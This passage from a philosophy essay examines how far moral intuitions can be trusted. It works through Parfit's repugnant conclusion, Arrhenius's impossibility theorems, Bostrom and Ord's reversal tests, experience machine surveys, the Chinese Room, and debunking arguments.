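The philosopher W. D. Ross would have rejected those odds. He thought that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, repay kindness and avoid harming others, and that no single principle explains them all. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he wrote that it is "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple". If morality depends on the many things people care about, it may well be as complicated as those things.

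Simple theories are useful even when the truth is complicated, because they are less likely to reproduce random errors. But they can still reproduce a systematic error. If our ruler had added 1 cm to every reading of the spring, the line y = x + 1 would have fitted the readings perfectly. Similarly, the simple principle that masters matter more than slaves could have fitted a slave owner's intuitions very well. We can measure the spring with another ruler, but new moral cases mostly give us more intuitions, which may share the bias of the old ones.

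Whether the misfits form a pattern also matters. A single reading far from the line is probably a mistake. But if every reading above 10 kg is too high, we should suspect that we have overstretched the spring and that the simple law no longer holds. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025), a commenter made a similar objection to Williamson. People do misuse words, the commenter wrote, but a theory of meaning should explain a robust pattern of use and not dismiss it as a mistake. The judgements about the surgeon and the sheriff also form a pattern, since in both cases someone kills an innocent person to save others. A utilitarian has to explain the whole pattern as an error.

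Utilitarianism also depends on intuitions. The principle that everyone should do whatever is best for themselves is as simple as utilitarianism, and people reject it largely because of what it implies about particular cases. Makin (2012) describes how philosophers support a principle by showing that it matches intuitions about cases, and then use it to reject the intuitions that don't match. There is nothing wrong with this in itself, and we did the same with the spring when we used five readings to draw the line and then used the line to question one of them.

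Most of the cases that support utilitarianism don't favour it over its closest rivals. When a rescuer can save either five people or one, and nobody has to be killed, it seems right to save the five. This judgement fits the utilitarian principle that we should always do the most good, but it fits equally well with the principle that we should do the most good without killing innocent people. The two principles disagree only about cases like the surgeon's. If utilitarians set aside judgements about those cases as unreliable, their only reason to prefer their own principle is that it is simpler.

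Critics don't need a better theory to resist this. Another commenter in the discussion of Williamson imagined a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but hasn't heard of any other geometry. She can reasonably suspend judgement about which geometry is true until someone works out an alternative.

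## Intuitions that cannot all be true

Someone who gives up utilitarianism because of the surgeon case can keep nearly all their other moral intuitions. That is harder in population ethics, which compares possible populations by how many people they contain and how well those people live. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit derived a conclusion he found unacceptable from principles that are hard to deny, and every way philosophers have tried to avoid it conflicts with some other strong intuition.

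Derek Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have very good lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

### Mere addition with numbers

Suppose we can measure how good a life is for the person living it. At 100 a life is excellent, at 1 it is barely worth living, and below 0 it is worse than no life at all. Population A consists of 10 billion people at 100. With these illustrative numbers, Parfit's argument goes:

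1. Add 10 billion people at 20, who live far away and affect nobody. The enlarged population, A+, is not worse than A, since the original people are as well off as before and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. Now put everyone in A+ at 65. The result, B, is better than A+, since the average rises from 60 to 65 and the inequality disappears.
3. So B is better than A.

We can repeat these steps with B by adding 20 billion people at a welfare level of 13, a fifth of the current level, and then moving everyone to 42.25. Each round doubles the population and multiplies the welfare level by 0.65.

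| Rounds | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Total welfare (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 40 | 42.25 | 1,690 |
| 5 | 320 | 11.6 | 3,713 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1.3 | 13,786 |

After ten rounds there are more than ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, and the argument implies that this is better than A.

Step 1 assumes that adding worthwhile lives without affecting anyone else never makes things worse (the mere addition principle). Step 2 assumes that if two outcomes contain the same people, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality is better (non-anti-egalitarianism). Step 3 assumes that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third (transitivity).

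The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that step 3 also assumes that A and A+ can be fully compared. If they can't, A+ could fail to be worse than A without being at least as good, and B could then be better than A+ without being better than A. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, avoids this problem by making the original people slightly better off when the new ones are added. He starts with a million people at welfare level 100, raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1, then puts all 100 million at 3. The first change benefits all the original people and adds only worthwhile lives, so it is hard to deny that it is an improvement.

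### Who rejects which premise

Most opponents of the repugnant conclusion reject mere addition. Average utilitarians reject it because they rank populations by average welfare, which falls from 100 to 60 in step 1. But their view also implies that a population of one person in constant torture is worse than a population of millions whose torture is very slightly milder.

Others set a critical level and hold that adding a life makes the world better only if that life is above the level. If the level is 25, a life at 20 counts as −5, so A+ is worse than A. But ten lives at 20 then count as −50, while a single life of suffering at −10 counts as −35. It would therefore be better to create the person who suffers than the ten people who are glad to be alive, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Some versions of the variable-value view, on which an extra life matters less the more people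 there are, also imply it.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. One version counts only people who exist in both outcomes being compared. It ranks A above B, because the original ten billion fall from 100 to 65. But it also ranks A+ level with A, and B above A+, so its rankings are not transitive. And if A and the final population had no members in common, this version could not rank A as better.

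Parfit later suggested that some goods are superior to others, so that no quantity of the lesser good can make up for losing the greater. He imagined people losing Mozart's music in the first round, Haydn's in the next, and so on until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. At some point equalising would then make things worse, although the total and the average both rise. But suppose we arrange kinds of day from wonderful to dull, with neighbours differing by as little as one pinprick. The view then implies that, for some pair of neighbours, some number of the better days outweighs any number of the worse ones.

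Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned transitivity. Huemer responds with the money pump argument. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. You start with A and pay a little to swap it for C, then a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to swap B for A. You now have A again, but less money. Someone who rejects transitivity can reply that the argument assumes it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer thinks the only reason anyone has to doubt this is that they already doubt transitivity.

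### Huemer and Tännsjö accept the conclusion

Huemer thinks we should keep the premises and accept the repugnant conclusion. He grants that we may sometimes reject an argument without finding its flaw, as with Zeno's arguments against motion. But he thinks we have more reason to revise an intuition if it conflicts with other firm intuitions, if several independent arguments count against it, or if we can explain how a mistake would produce it. An intuition is also more suspect if no theory explains why it would be true, or if a natural theory explains why it would be false. He argues that the intuition against the repugnant conclusion does badly on all of these criteria.

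The number of conflicting intuitions can't settle the matter, as the earlier calculation with three intuitive premises showed. Huemer's case therefore depends heavily on showing that this intuition is less reliable than the others. He suspects four errors:

- **Egoism.** We imagine living in each world and notice that we would prefer to live in A. This ignores how many people get to live in the larger one.
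- **Large numbers.** Huemer tells of a man who panics on hearing that the sun will burn out in five billion years and relaxes when the lecturer repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five million. Beyond a certain size, all numbers feel much the same.
- **Adding up small amounts.** Someone who saves 50 cents a day may not expect it to come to more than $9,000 in fifty years. Similarly, we may not see how much good many slightly good lives contain.
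- **Misjudging poor lives.** When we try to picture a life barely worth living, we may picture one that is actually bad.

All four are plausible, but some are easy to control for. We can scale Huemer's example down to one person at welfare level 100 and a hundred people at level 3. We can picture a hundred people, so if the single excellent life still seems better, our trouble with huge numbers is not the reason.

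Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts the repugnant conclusion, and he particularly stresses that we misjudge the lives it describes. He thinks even comfortable people in rich countries live not far above the point where life stops being worth living. The enormous population would then live roughly as we do, which is much less repugnant. This makes the conclusion easier to accept only for people who share his low estimate of ordinary lives. It also makes A harder to imagine, since its members would be far happier than anyone we know.

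### Arrhenius's theorems

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no theory can meet certain sets of conditions that each seem very hard to deny. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) requires a theory to avoid the very repugnant conclusion but not the repugnant conclusion itself. The very repugnant conclusion is worse because the larger population also includes people who suffer terribly. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, implies it. If 10 billion people live in torment at −100 and 2,100 billion have lives at 1, the total is 1,100 billion, which is more than A's 1,000 billion.

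His five conditions are, roughly:

1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anybody's in the other, the equal population is better.
2. **General non-extreme priority.** If enough people go from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones, this makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
3. **Non-elitism.** It is worth making one well-off person slightly worse off in order to raise enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
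4. **Weak non-sadism.** Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding them is never better than adding people with worthwhile lives, however many.
5. **Weak quality addition.** Whatever population we start with, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five. The proof repeats small trades, much as Parfit's argument does. For instance, Arrhenius applies non-elitism many times to show that a population with some excellent lives and enough poor ones is no better than a population of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off than the poor were.

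By Adams's rule, if five claims can't all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. So nobody can consistently be more than 80% sure of all five, even though each seems more certain than that when we consider it alone.

Some philosophers face no contradiction because they never accepted all the conditions. Simon Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone who is suffering, even slightly, so he rejects general non-extreme priority. A person who rejects mere addition may also resist weak non-sadism. If a vast number of mediocre lives can spoil an excellent world, perhaps they can spoil it more than a smaller number of terrible lives would. A more technical response is to deny that we can always get from one welfare level to another in finitely many small steps. That allows theories on which some goods are superior to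 others, but it is hard to say where the large step would be, since we can usually make a life slightly worse by adding a moment of pain.

### What the joint statement of 2021 claims

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also argue that the difficulty of avoiding the conclusion is no reason to think ethics incoherent, and that a theory's other properties may be decisive. They do not say that the conclusion is true. Tännsjö signed the statement, but other signatories doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the conclusion to mean anything, or think that populations so large could never exist and that a theory's verdicts on realistic choices matter more. The statement also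 quotes a late paper in which Parfit wrote, "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible."

Parfit's remark is too strong as a general rule, since it would also rule out Moore's reply to the sceptic. The statement itself denies only that implying the repugnant conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, so a reader can accept the statement and still count the implication heavily against total utilitarianism.

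Spears and Budolfson, two of the signatories, make a more ambitious argument in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). They point out that every real choice leaves some lives unaffected, such as those of people who have already died. Once we include these lives, even average utilitarianism can favour adding a vast number of poor lives over adding fewer excellent ones. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of −10. Adding 10 billion people at 100 would raise the average to 0, but adding 2,000 billion at 1 would raise it to about 0.5. They prove that every plausible way of ranking populations gives a result of this kind in some situation, and conclude that avoiding such results can't help us choose between theories. Spears and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion about variable-value views in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), using plausible assumptions about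 the size and welfare of the world's population over time.

The theories still differ in when they reach this result. Total utilitarianism prefers the vast population whatever the background, while average utilitarianism prefers it only against certain backgrounds, such as the one in this example, where past lives were bad. If the result is a flaw, some theories may have it in more cases than others.

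Other critics objected to the form of the statement. In the forum discussion *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim but thought that publishing something so much like a petition set a bad precedent for philosophy. Another complained that it put social pressure on readers without offering much argument. Someone also asked how we could know that thirty equally prominent people wouldn't sign the opposite statement. Dean Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The signatures show that the conclusion has serious defenders, which newcomers might doubt because of its name. But nobody surveyed the field, so the signatures don't show what most experts think.

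### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a similar conflict about risk. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²², so you will almost certainly die that night.

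If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this reckless, because they also imply that a tiny chance of something vast enough is better than any sure good. A timid theory denies that some trade is an improvement, so in that trade you may refuse ten times as much life to avoid lowering your chance of getting it by one part in a thousand. The remaining option is to deny that betterness is transitive.

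The heuristic that makes it seem as if losing one hair never makes a man bald leads us to overlook small changes. It doesn't readily explain the appeal of this argument or Parfit's, because although both proceed by small steps, the steps involve large gains. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and each of Parfit's rounds raises total welfare by 30%. A critic of the steps has to explain why such gains would stop outweighing the losses, not only that small losses add up. However, we have even less experience of 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years than of ten trillion people, which is a reason to distrust our reactions to the last ticket.

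### Knowing that common sense is wrong before knowing where

Bryan Frances thinks we can learn something from a paradox without solving it. His main example in *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* is about wealth. Nobody with less than one cent is rich. If nobody with less than one cent is rich, then nobody with less than two cents is rich, and so on up to a trillion dollars. But some people with less than a trillion dollars are rich. These claims all seem true, but they lead to a contradiction using only repeated modus ponens.

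Either one of the claims is untrue, or modus ponens sometimes leads from truths to an untruth, or a contradiction is true. Philosophers' common sense rejects all three, so Frances concludes that some part of common sense is wrong, whatever the solution turns out to be. In *The Epistemic Consequences of Paradox*, Frances adds a fourth possibility, that a hidden ambiguity blocks the derivation, but considers it just as counterintuitive.

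Even if one of the hundred trillion claims is false, we could remain almost certain of each, as with the lottery tickets. But most people are also sure of the general claim that one cent never makes the difference between being rich and not being rich. If we use that as a single premise, only three claims conflict: people with less than a cent aren't rich, some people with less than a trillion dollars are, and one cent never makes the difference. By Adams's rule, someone who is almost certain of the first two has to give up the third.

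Frances infers that the Moorean response is unreliable. If common sense contradicts itself, a policy of always siding with it must sometimes lead to error. But a Moorean can trust some common-sense claims more than others, and nobody solves this paradox by concluding that beggars are rich. Frances allows that everyday claims may all be true and that the errors may lie in logic or in philosophers' general principles. Philosophers would then have less reason to trust their judgement about such principles, including those they use against common sense. He thinks a wise philosopher who understood this would suspend judgement about a great many claims.

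In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every well-developed theory of the mind's place in the world is bizarre in some way. Materialists, who think that everything is physical, have trouble explaining why a country isn't conscious, given that its citizens exchange information and respond together to their surroundings in complicated ways. Dualists, who believe in immaterial minds, have to explain how such minds move bodies and which animals have them. Idealists hold that only minds and what depends on them exist. Schwitzgebel suspects that common sense about these matters is incoherent, in which case no coherent theory could respect all of it. He also thinks that none of these theories has enough evidence to compel belief.

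If he is right, showing that a theory of mind has a bizarre consequence is only weak evidence against it, because its rivals have bizarre consequences too. The same would be true in population ethics if every theory has a repugnant consequence. Such consequences still count for something, since one theory may contradict much more of common sense than another, or contradict parts of it we have better reason to trust. His case also rests partly on the failures of theories so far, and a theory nobody has thought of yet could do better.

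### What people say about populations

Philosophers' reports of what is repugnant may not match other people's reactions. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants for *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which fits the mere addition principle. They also thought a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good on balance.

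Participants who compared populations favoured both higher total welfare and higher average welfare, although the two can conflict. Some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the new people suffered less than the existing ones, because this raised the average. That is close to the consequence that leads most philosophers to reject average utilitarianism. Participants leaned more towards the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect. This is some evidence that the average appeals to people on a quick impression, but the prompt may also have encouraged them to do sums.

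In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Philipp Schoenegger and Ben Grodeck asked participants about general principles of population ethics and about particular cases that conflicted with them. Participants tended to resolve the conflict by keeping their judgement about the case and giving up the principle. Huemer recommends the opposite for the repugnant conclusion. The result shows which intuitions feel firmer, but a firm intuition can still come from one of the errors Huemer lists.

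### When everything fits and is still wrong

Someone in this position could follow the method of reflective equilibrium. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath doubt that this is sufficient. They imagine a person whose considered judgements include the claim that we are sometimes morally required to kill people at random. He applies the method faultlessly, finds principles that fit, and keeps the claim. His beliefs are now in equilibrium, but this one is still unreasonable for him to hold.

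The man could meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement, though a defender might say that such a claim can't be one. If a considered judgement also has to be reasonable, then the method depends on some other way of telling which starting points are reasonable, and Kelly and McGrath think that most of the interesting work would be in finding it.

The same problem arises in population ethics from less strange starting points. Huemer can reach equilibrium by giving up the intuition against the repugnant conclusion, and someone else can by giving up mere addition. An anti-realist may accept that both have finished their work. But if one of the populations really is better than the other, at least one of these two people is wrong, and neither can find out which by making their beliefs more coherent.

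## Testing an intuition by changing the case

We can test whether an intuition is mistaken by changing the case that produces it and seeing whether the judgement changes too. If the judgement changes when we alter only an irrelevant detail, or stays the same when we alter something important, it probably doesn't depend on the facts that would make it true. Every such test assumes that we know which details matter, and people who dispute the results are usually disputing that assumption.

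### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred what they had, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their unreliable service and 6% preferred the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord cite such findings as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their test for it goes as follows:

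1. Take a proposal to change some quantity that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether a change in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics predict that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, invent deadlier weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make people slightly less intelligent by an equally safe method. Hardly any critics would say yes. Those who say no have to believe that human intelligence is at a level where a small change in either direction would make the world worse. Very few possible levels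 are like that, so this would be a surprising coincidence.

If something had adjusted a trait to its current level, as people adjust a thermostat, it would be no coincidence for that level to be the best one. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that it has done the same for intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy, which mattered more when food was scarce, and natural selection favours whatever helps people reproduce, whether or not it improves their lives.

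Critics can also defend the present level of intelligence without claiming it is the best one, just as the United States might reasonably keep its old units because switching to metric would cost too much. Bostrom and Ord reply that the difficulties of adapting to higher intelligence would be temporary, while the benefits would last. Critics who say the treatment is too risky also have to count the dangers that cleverer people could prevent, such as pandemics. A critic with a person-affecting view may see no reason to create people with better lives. But most people think becoming less intelligent would be bad for them personally, so they need a reason to deny that becoming more intelligent would be good for them.

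People pass the test if they welcome the opposite change or can explain why we should stay where we are. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he may pass, but passing removes only one reason to doubt his view. If critics of the treatment fail, that doesn't show the treatment would be good, but it is a reason to trust their judgement less, because their view requires a coincidence they can't explain. The test is also less decisive for large changes. The best level of intelligence, for example, could quite plausibly lie somewhere between ours and one a hundred times higher.

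### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for people who appeal to the costs or risks of change. A poison that causes mild brain damage has entered the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. With invented scores for average intelligence, the story looks like this:

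| Stage | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison arrives | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| People take the therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| Poison disappears | 0 | +10 | 110 |

Nearly everyone would say that people should take the therapy when the poison arrives. Adding new poison at the end to stop the average from rising to 110 seems absurd. But if it is better to let the average rise to 110, then using the therapy in a world without any poison should also have been better, since the result is the same.

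Keeping the status quo means keeping the score at 100 in the first choice and not intervening in the second, so the test separates two things that people normally defend together. It also accounts for the burdens of change, because schools would have to adapt to cleverer children whether the average rose through therapy or because the poison disappeared.

One weakness is that people may refuse to add the poison because poisoning anyone is wrong, even if a score of 110 would have worse consequences than 100. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral rules and say they are comparing only consequences, but our reaction to the story may still depend on those rules. It would be safer to ask whether people should be glad when the poison disappears on its own.

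The double reversal test doesn't always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, we would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. Suppose people had been taking growth hormone to offset something that was making them shorter. If that cause then disappeared, they might sensibly stop taking the hormone, so the test gives no reason to make people taller.

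### Entering and leaving the experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a reductio against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great novel, while you float in a tank and believe it is all real. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine would be better for you than an ordinary one. Most people would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers concluded that contact with reality matters in itself.

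In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the case, and in 2010 Felipe De Brigard tried this by asking undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, which they could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions, each given to 24 students according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018). De Brigard didn't ask his students about Nozick's original case, so the first row of the table comes from Weijers's survey of students in New Zealand, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013).

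| Choice | Students | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the machine | 79 | 84% |
| Whether to leave it, with no details of the real life | 24 | 54% |
| Whether to leave it for a maximum security prison | 24 | 13% |
| Whether to leave it to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |

If people refused to enter the machine only because they wanted a real life, most of them should also want to leave it. De Brigard's explanation is that they don't want to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real. In another version, he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay. These samples are very small, and with 24 students, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 72%. But Basil Smith later ran a similar version on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

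*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) summarises a different objection from Smith. Someone who leaves the machine loses every friend and relative they have known, and it is rational to want to keep them. If so, the original and reversed cases differ in a way that matters. To test the importance of relationships, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to enter an experience machine, and 42% said yes. When he told another 101 people that all their friends and relatives had already decided to enter machines of their own, 68% said yes.

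Weijers had also tried to write a version with no status quo. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose one kind of life permanently. Of 77 students, 55% thought the machine would be better for him, compared with 16% who would have entered Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point difference to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris a past in both worlds. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, but even then the bias accounts for at most 24 of the 40 points.

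Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the majority who chose the machine for Boris needn't be hedonists. They may think that reality and pleasure both matter, but that the extra pleasure matters more in this case. That view would also explain why far more of De Brigard's students chose the millionaire's life than the prison. When Cosker-Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

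A hedonist should have judged the two lives equally good, but the survey didn't offer that answer. However, participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious problem is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should still choose reality for Boris, since he loses nothing by it and reality might be worth something. So the result is evidence that people place some value on reality, but not that they would give up much happiness for it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in.

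### Turning the knobs on the Chinese Room

Daniel Dennett calls thought experiments like Nozick's "intuition pumps". He recommends varying every detail of the case, like turning each knob on a machine, to see which details produce the intuition. He took this advice from Douglas Hofstadter, and they applied it to John Searle's Chinese Room in *The Mind's I* (1981).

Searle argues against the claim that running the right program is enough to understand a language. In his story, which the blog Rationally Speaking quotes, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he sends out correct answers by following the book. If running the right program were enough, following the book would make the man understand Chinese. He clearly doesn't, so Searle concludes that a computer running the same program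 wouldn't understand Chinese either.

Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the book and the symbols, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answers by changing the case. He imagines that the man memorises the book and does all the work in his head, outdoors. Searle argues that the man would then contain the whole system and still not understand any Chinese.

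Hofstadter and Dennett consider five settings that can vary in a thought experiment like Searle's: what the system is made of, how closely it imitates a brain, how big it is, how big the person working it is, and how fast that person works. To see why speed matters, suppose the program needs a trillion steps to produce one answer. A man who carried out one step per second would take more than 30,000 years. When we picture someone looking up symbols in a book and passing out a reply, we imagine a far simpler process than Searle's argument requires, so it isn't surprising that we find no understanding in it.

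Other details of Searle's Chinese room can be changed too. If the instructions copy every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man is small enough to fit inside a skull and works as fast as the cells do, the system becomes more like a person who speaks Chinese. Many people then become less sure that it understands nothing. Hofstadter and Dennett think the original details produce the intuition by making us attend to the man and ignore the system.

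Searle had already considered a program that imitates a brain. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, arranged like the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He also denied that his argument depends on the details of the case. A program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their shape, and he holds that such rules are never enough to give the symbols meaning, however fast or detailed the processing. He agrees that a real brain understands Chinese, but attributes this to what its cells do physically, not to any program it runs.

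This answer relies mostly on the premise that symbol handling is never enough for meaning. If people accept the premise because of the man in the room, then the doubts about speed and complexity weaken it. If it seems true to them without the story, it is a separate intuition, which they would have to weigh against their reasons for thinking that a brain is a kind of computer. Changing the details of the case shows that our first reaction to the room is poor evidence that it doesn't understand Chinese, but doesn't show that it does.

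### Changing the numbers

Some intuitions are supposed to be about quantities, so we can test whether they change when the quantities do. In a 1993 experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for people told that the nets would save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. We can learn very little from these answers about how much anyone values a bird's life. The survey also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so some people may have been thinking about the fraction of birds rather than the number. Even so, the average offer was only 10% higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

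Before using this test on a moral judgement, we need to decide how the judgement should respond to the change. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong should give the same answer whether it would save five people or 500, and this wouldn't show that they had ignored the numbers. Someone who thinks that killing is wrong unless enough lives depend on it should eventually change their answer as the number rises. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found in 2014 that people were more willing to approve of killing one person to save 500 than to save five. So at least some of these judgements respond to the number of lives, which is evidence against the idea that people react only to the killing.

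### Whether people accept the stipulations

Philosophers often add a stipulation to remove a complication, such as that nobody will ever find out what the surgeon did. Readers may understand the stipulation without letting it affect their judgement. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suggests why. If we form an intuition by matching a case to similar things we have experienced, a very short story will remind us of real situations, whose details will influence us even though the story leaves them out.

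This matters for the surgeon because a small doubt could change what utilitarianism recommends. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the secret will get out, and that 50 people would then die because they were afraid to go to hospital. The operation would save four lives on balance but cause five further deaths on average. This reader could judge it wrong for purely utilitarian reasons, and that judgement would not count against utilitarianism.

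The obvious way to test for such doubts is to ask people what they think would happen. In 2018 Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues reported seven studies with 968 participants, using stories like the trolley cases. The stories stated what each action would lead to, but participants relied on their own estimates of how likely those outcomes were, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. People can therefore judge two stories with the same stated outcomes differently because they find one easier to believe.

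Researchers have found similar problems with the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the people in Weijers's study who refused to enter Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored what the story stipulated, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy didn't seem to help in a study by Guido Löhr, where 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored a stipulation or added something to the story, compared with 39% of other people.

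These people might have refused even if they had accepted the story. Weijers recorded 66 refusals and 13 acceptances. If we leave them out, which removes a third of the refusals, 44 of the remaining 57 people (77%) still refuse. So the failure to accept the stipulations doesn't explain why Nozick's case seems to count against hedonism, although some of the remaining people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

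### What an inconsistency proves

In the table of experience machine results, 84% of one group refused to enter the machine and 46% of another chose to stay in it. If the two groups were alike, at least 30% of people would both refuse to enter and choose to stay. Three claims then conflict: that it would be worse to enter the machine, that it would be worse to leave it, and that there is no relevant difference between the two choices. At least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

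De Brigard's result is often used to discredit people's refusal to enter the experience machine, but status quo bias could equally explain why people already in it choose to stay. Cosker-Rowland and Weijers both make this point. Weijers wrote his story about Boris to try to find a judgement that the bias doesn't affect in either direction. A third case like this can help to decide between two conflicting judgements, but Boris's case divided people almost equally.

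Someone can also keep both judgements and insist that the cases differ in a relevant way, even if they can't say how. This can be an evasion, but they may be relying on tacit knowledge. Smith and Weijers later found evidence that relationships affect the choice, so anyone who suspected in 2010 that De Brigard's reversal changed something important would have been at least partly right.

But by Adams's rule, a person who is 90% sure of each judgement has to be at least 80% sure that there is a relevant difference between the cases. It would be hard to justify that much confidence after a long search had found nothing. A slave owner could also have claimed that his own children differed from the children he enslaved in some way he couldn't describe.

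The best way to support such a claim is to propose a difference and test it on new cases. Most people think that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that the surgeon may not operate. One suggestion is that the surgeon uses the young man's body to save the others, whereas the bystander doesn't need the one person to be there. Thomson tested this by adding a loop of track, so that the trolley would come round and hit the five from the other side unless the one person's body stopped it. She didn't think a few extra metres of track could make it wrong to turn the trolley. If she is right, that suggestion fails, and a critic of utilitarianism has to look for another difference or become less confident that there is one.

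## Testing an intuition by explaining where it comes from

Besides changing a case to find out what an intuition depends on, we can ask why people have the intuition in the first place. If they would have it whether or not it was true, then their having it is no evidence that it is true. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes the general form. For an intuition that P, it runs:

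1. People have the intuition because of some cause, K.
2. K does not track the truth about P.
3. So the intuition gives no support to P.

Roughly, a cause tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false. A coin toss doesn't do this, so anyone who realises they chose a belief by tossing a coin should give it up. Kahane also mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

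Rejecting a view because of where it came from is often a mistake. One medical theory traces Karl Marx's ideas about alienation to a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, a critic still has to answer the reasons Marx gave for his ideas. The disease may only have prompted him to look for those reasons. But someone who accepts a claim just because it seems true has no further reasons to offer, so it matters much more why it seems true.

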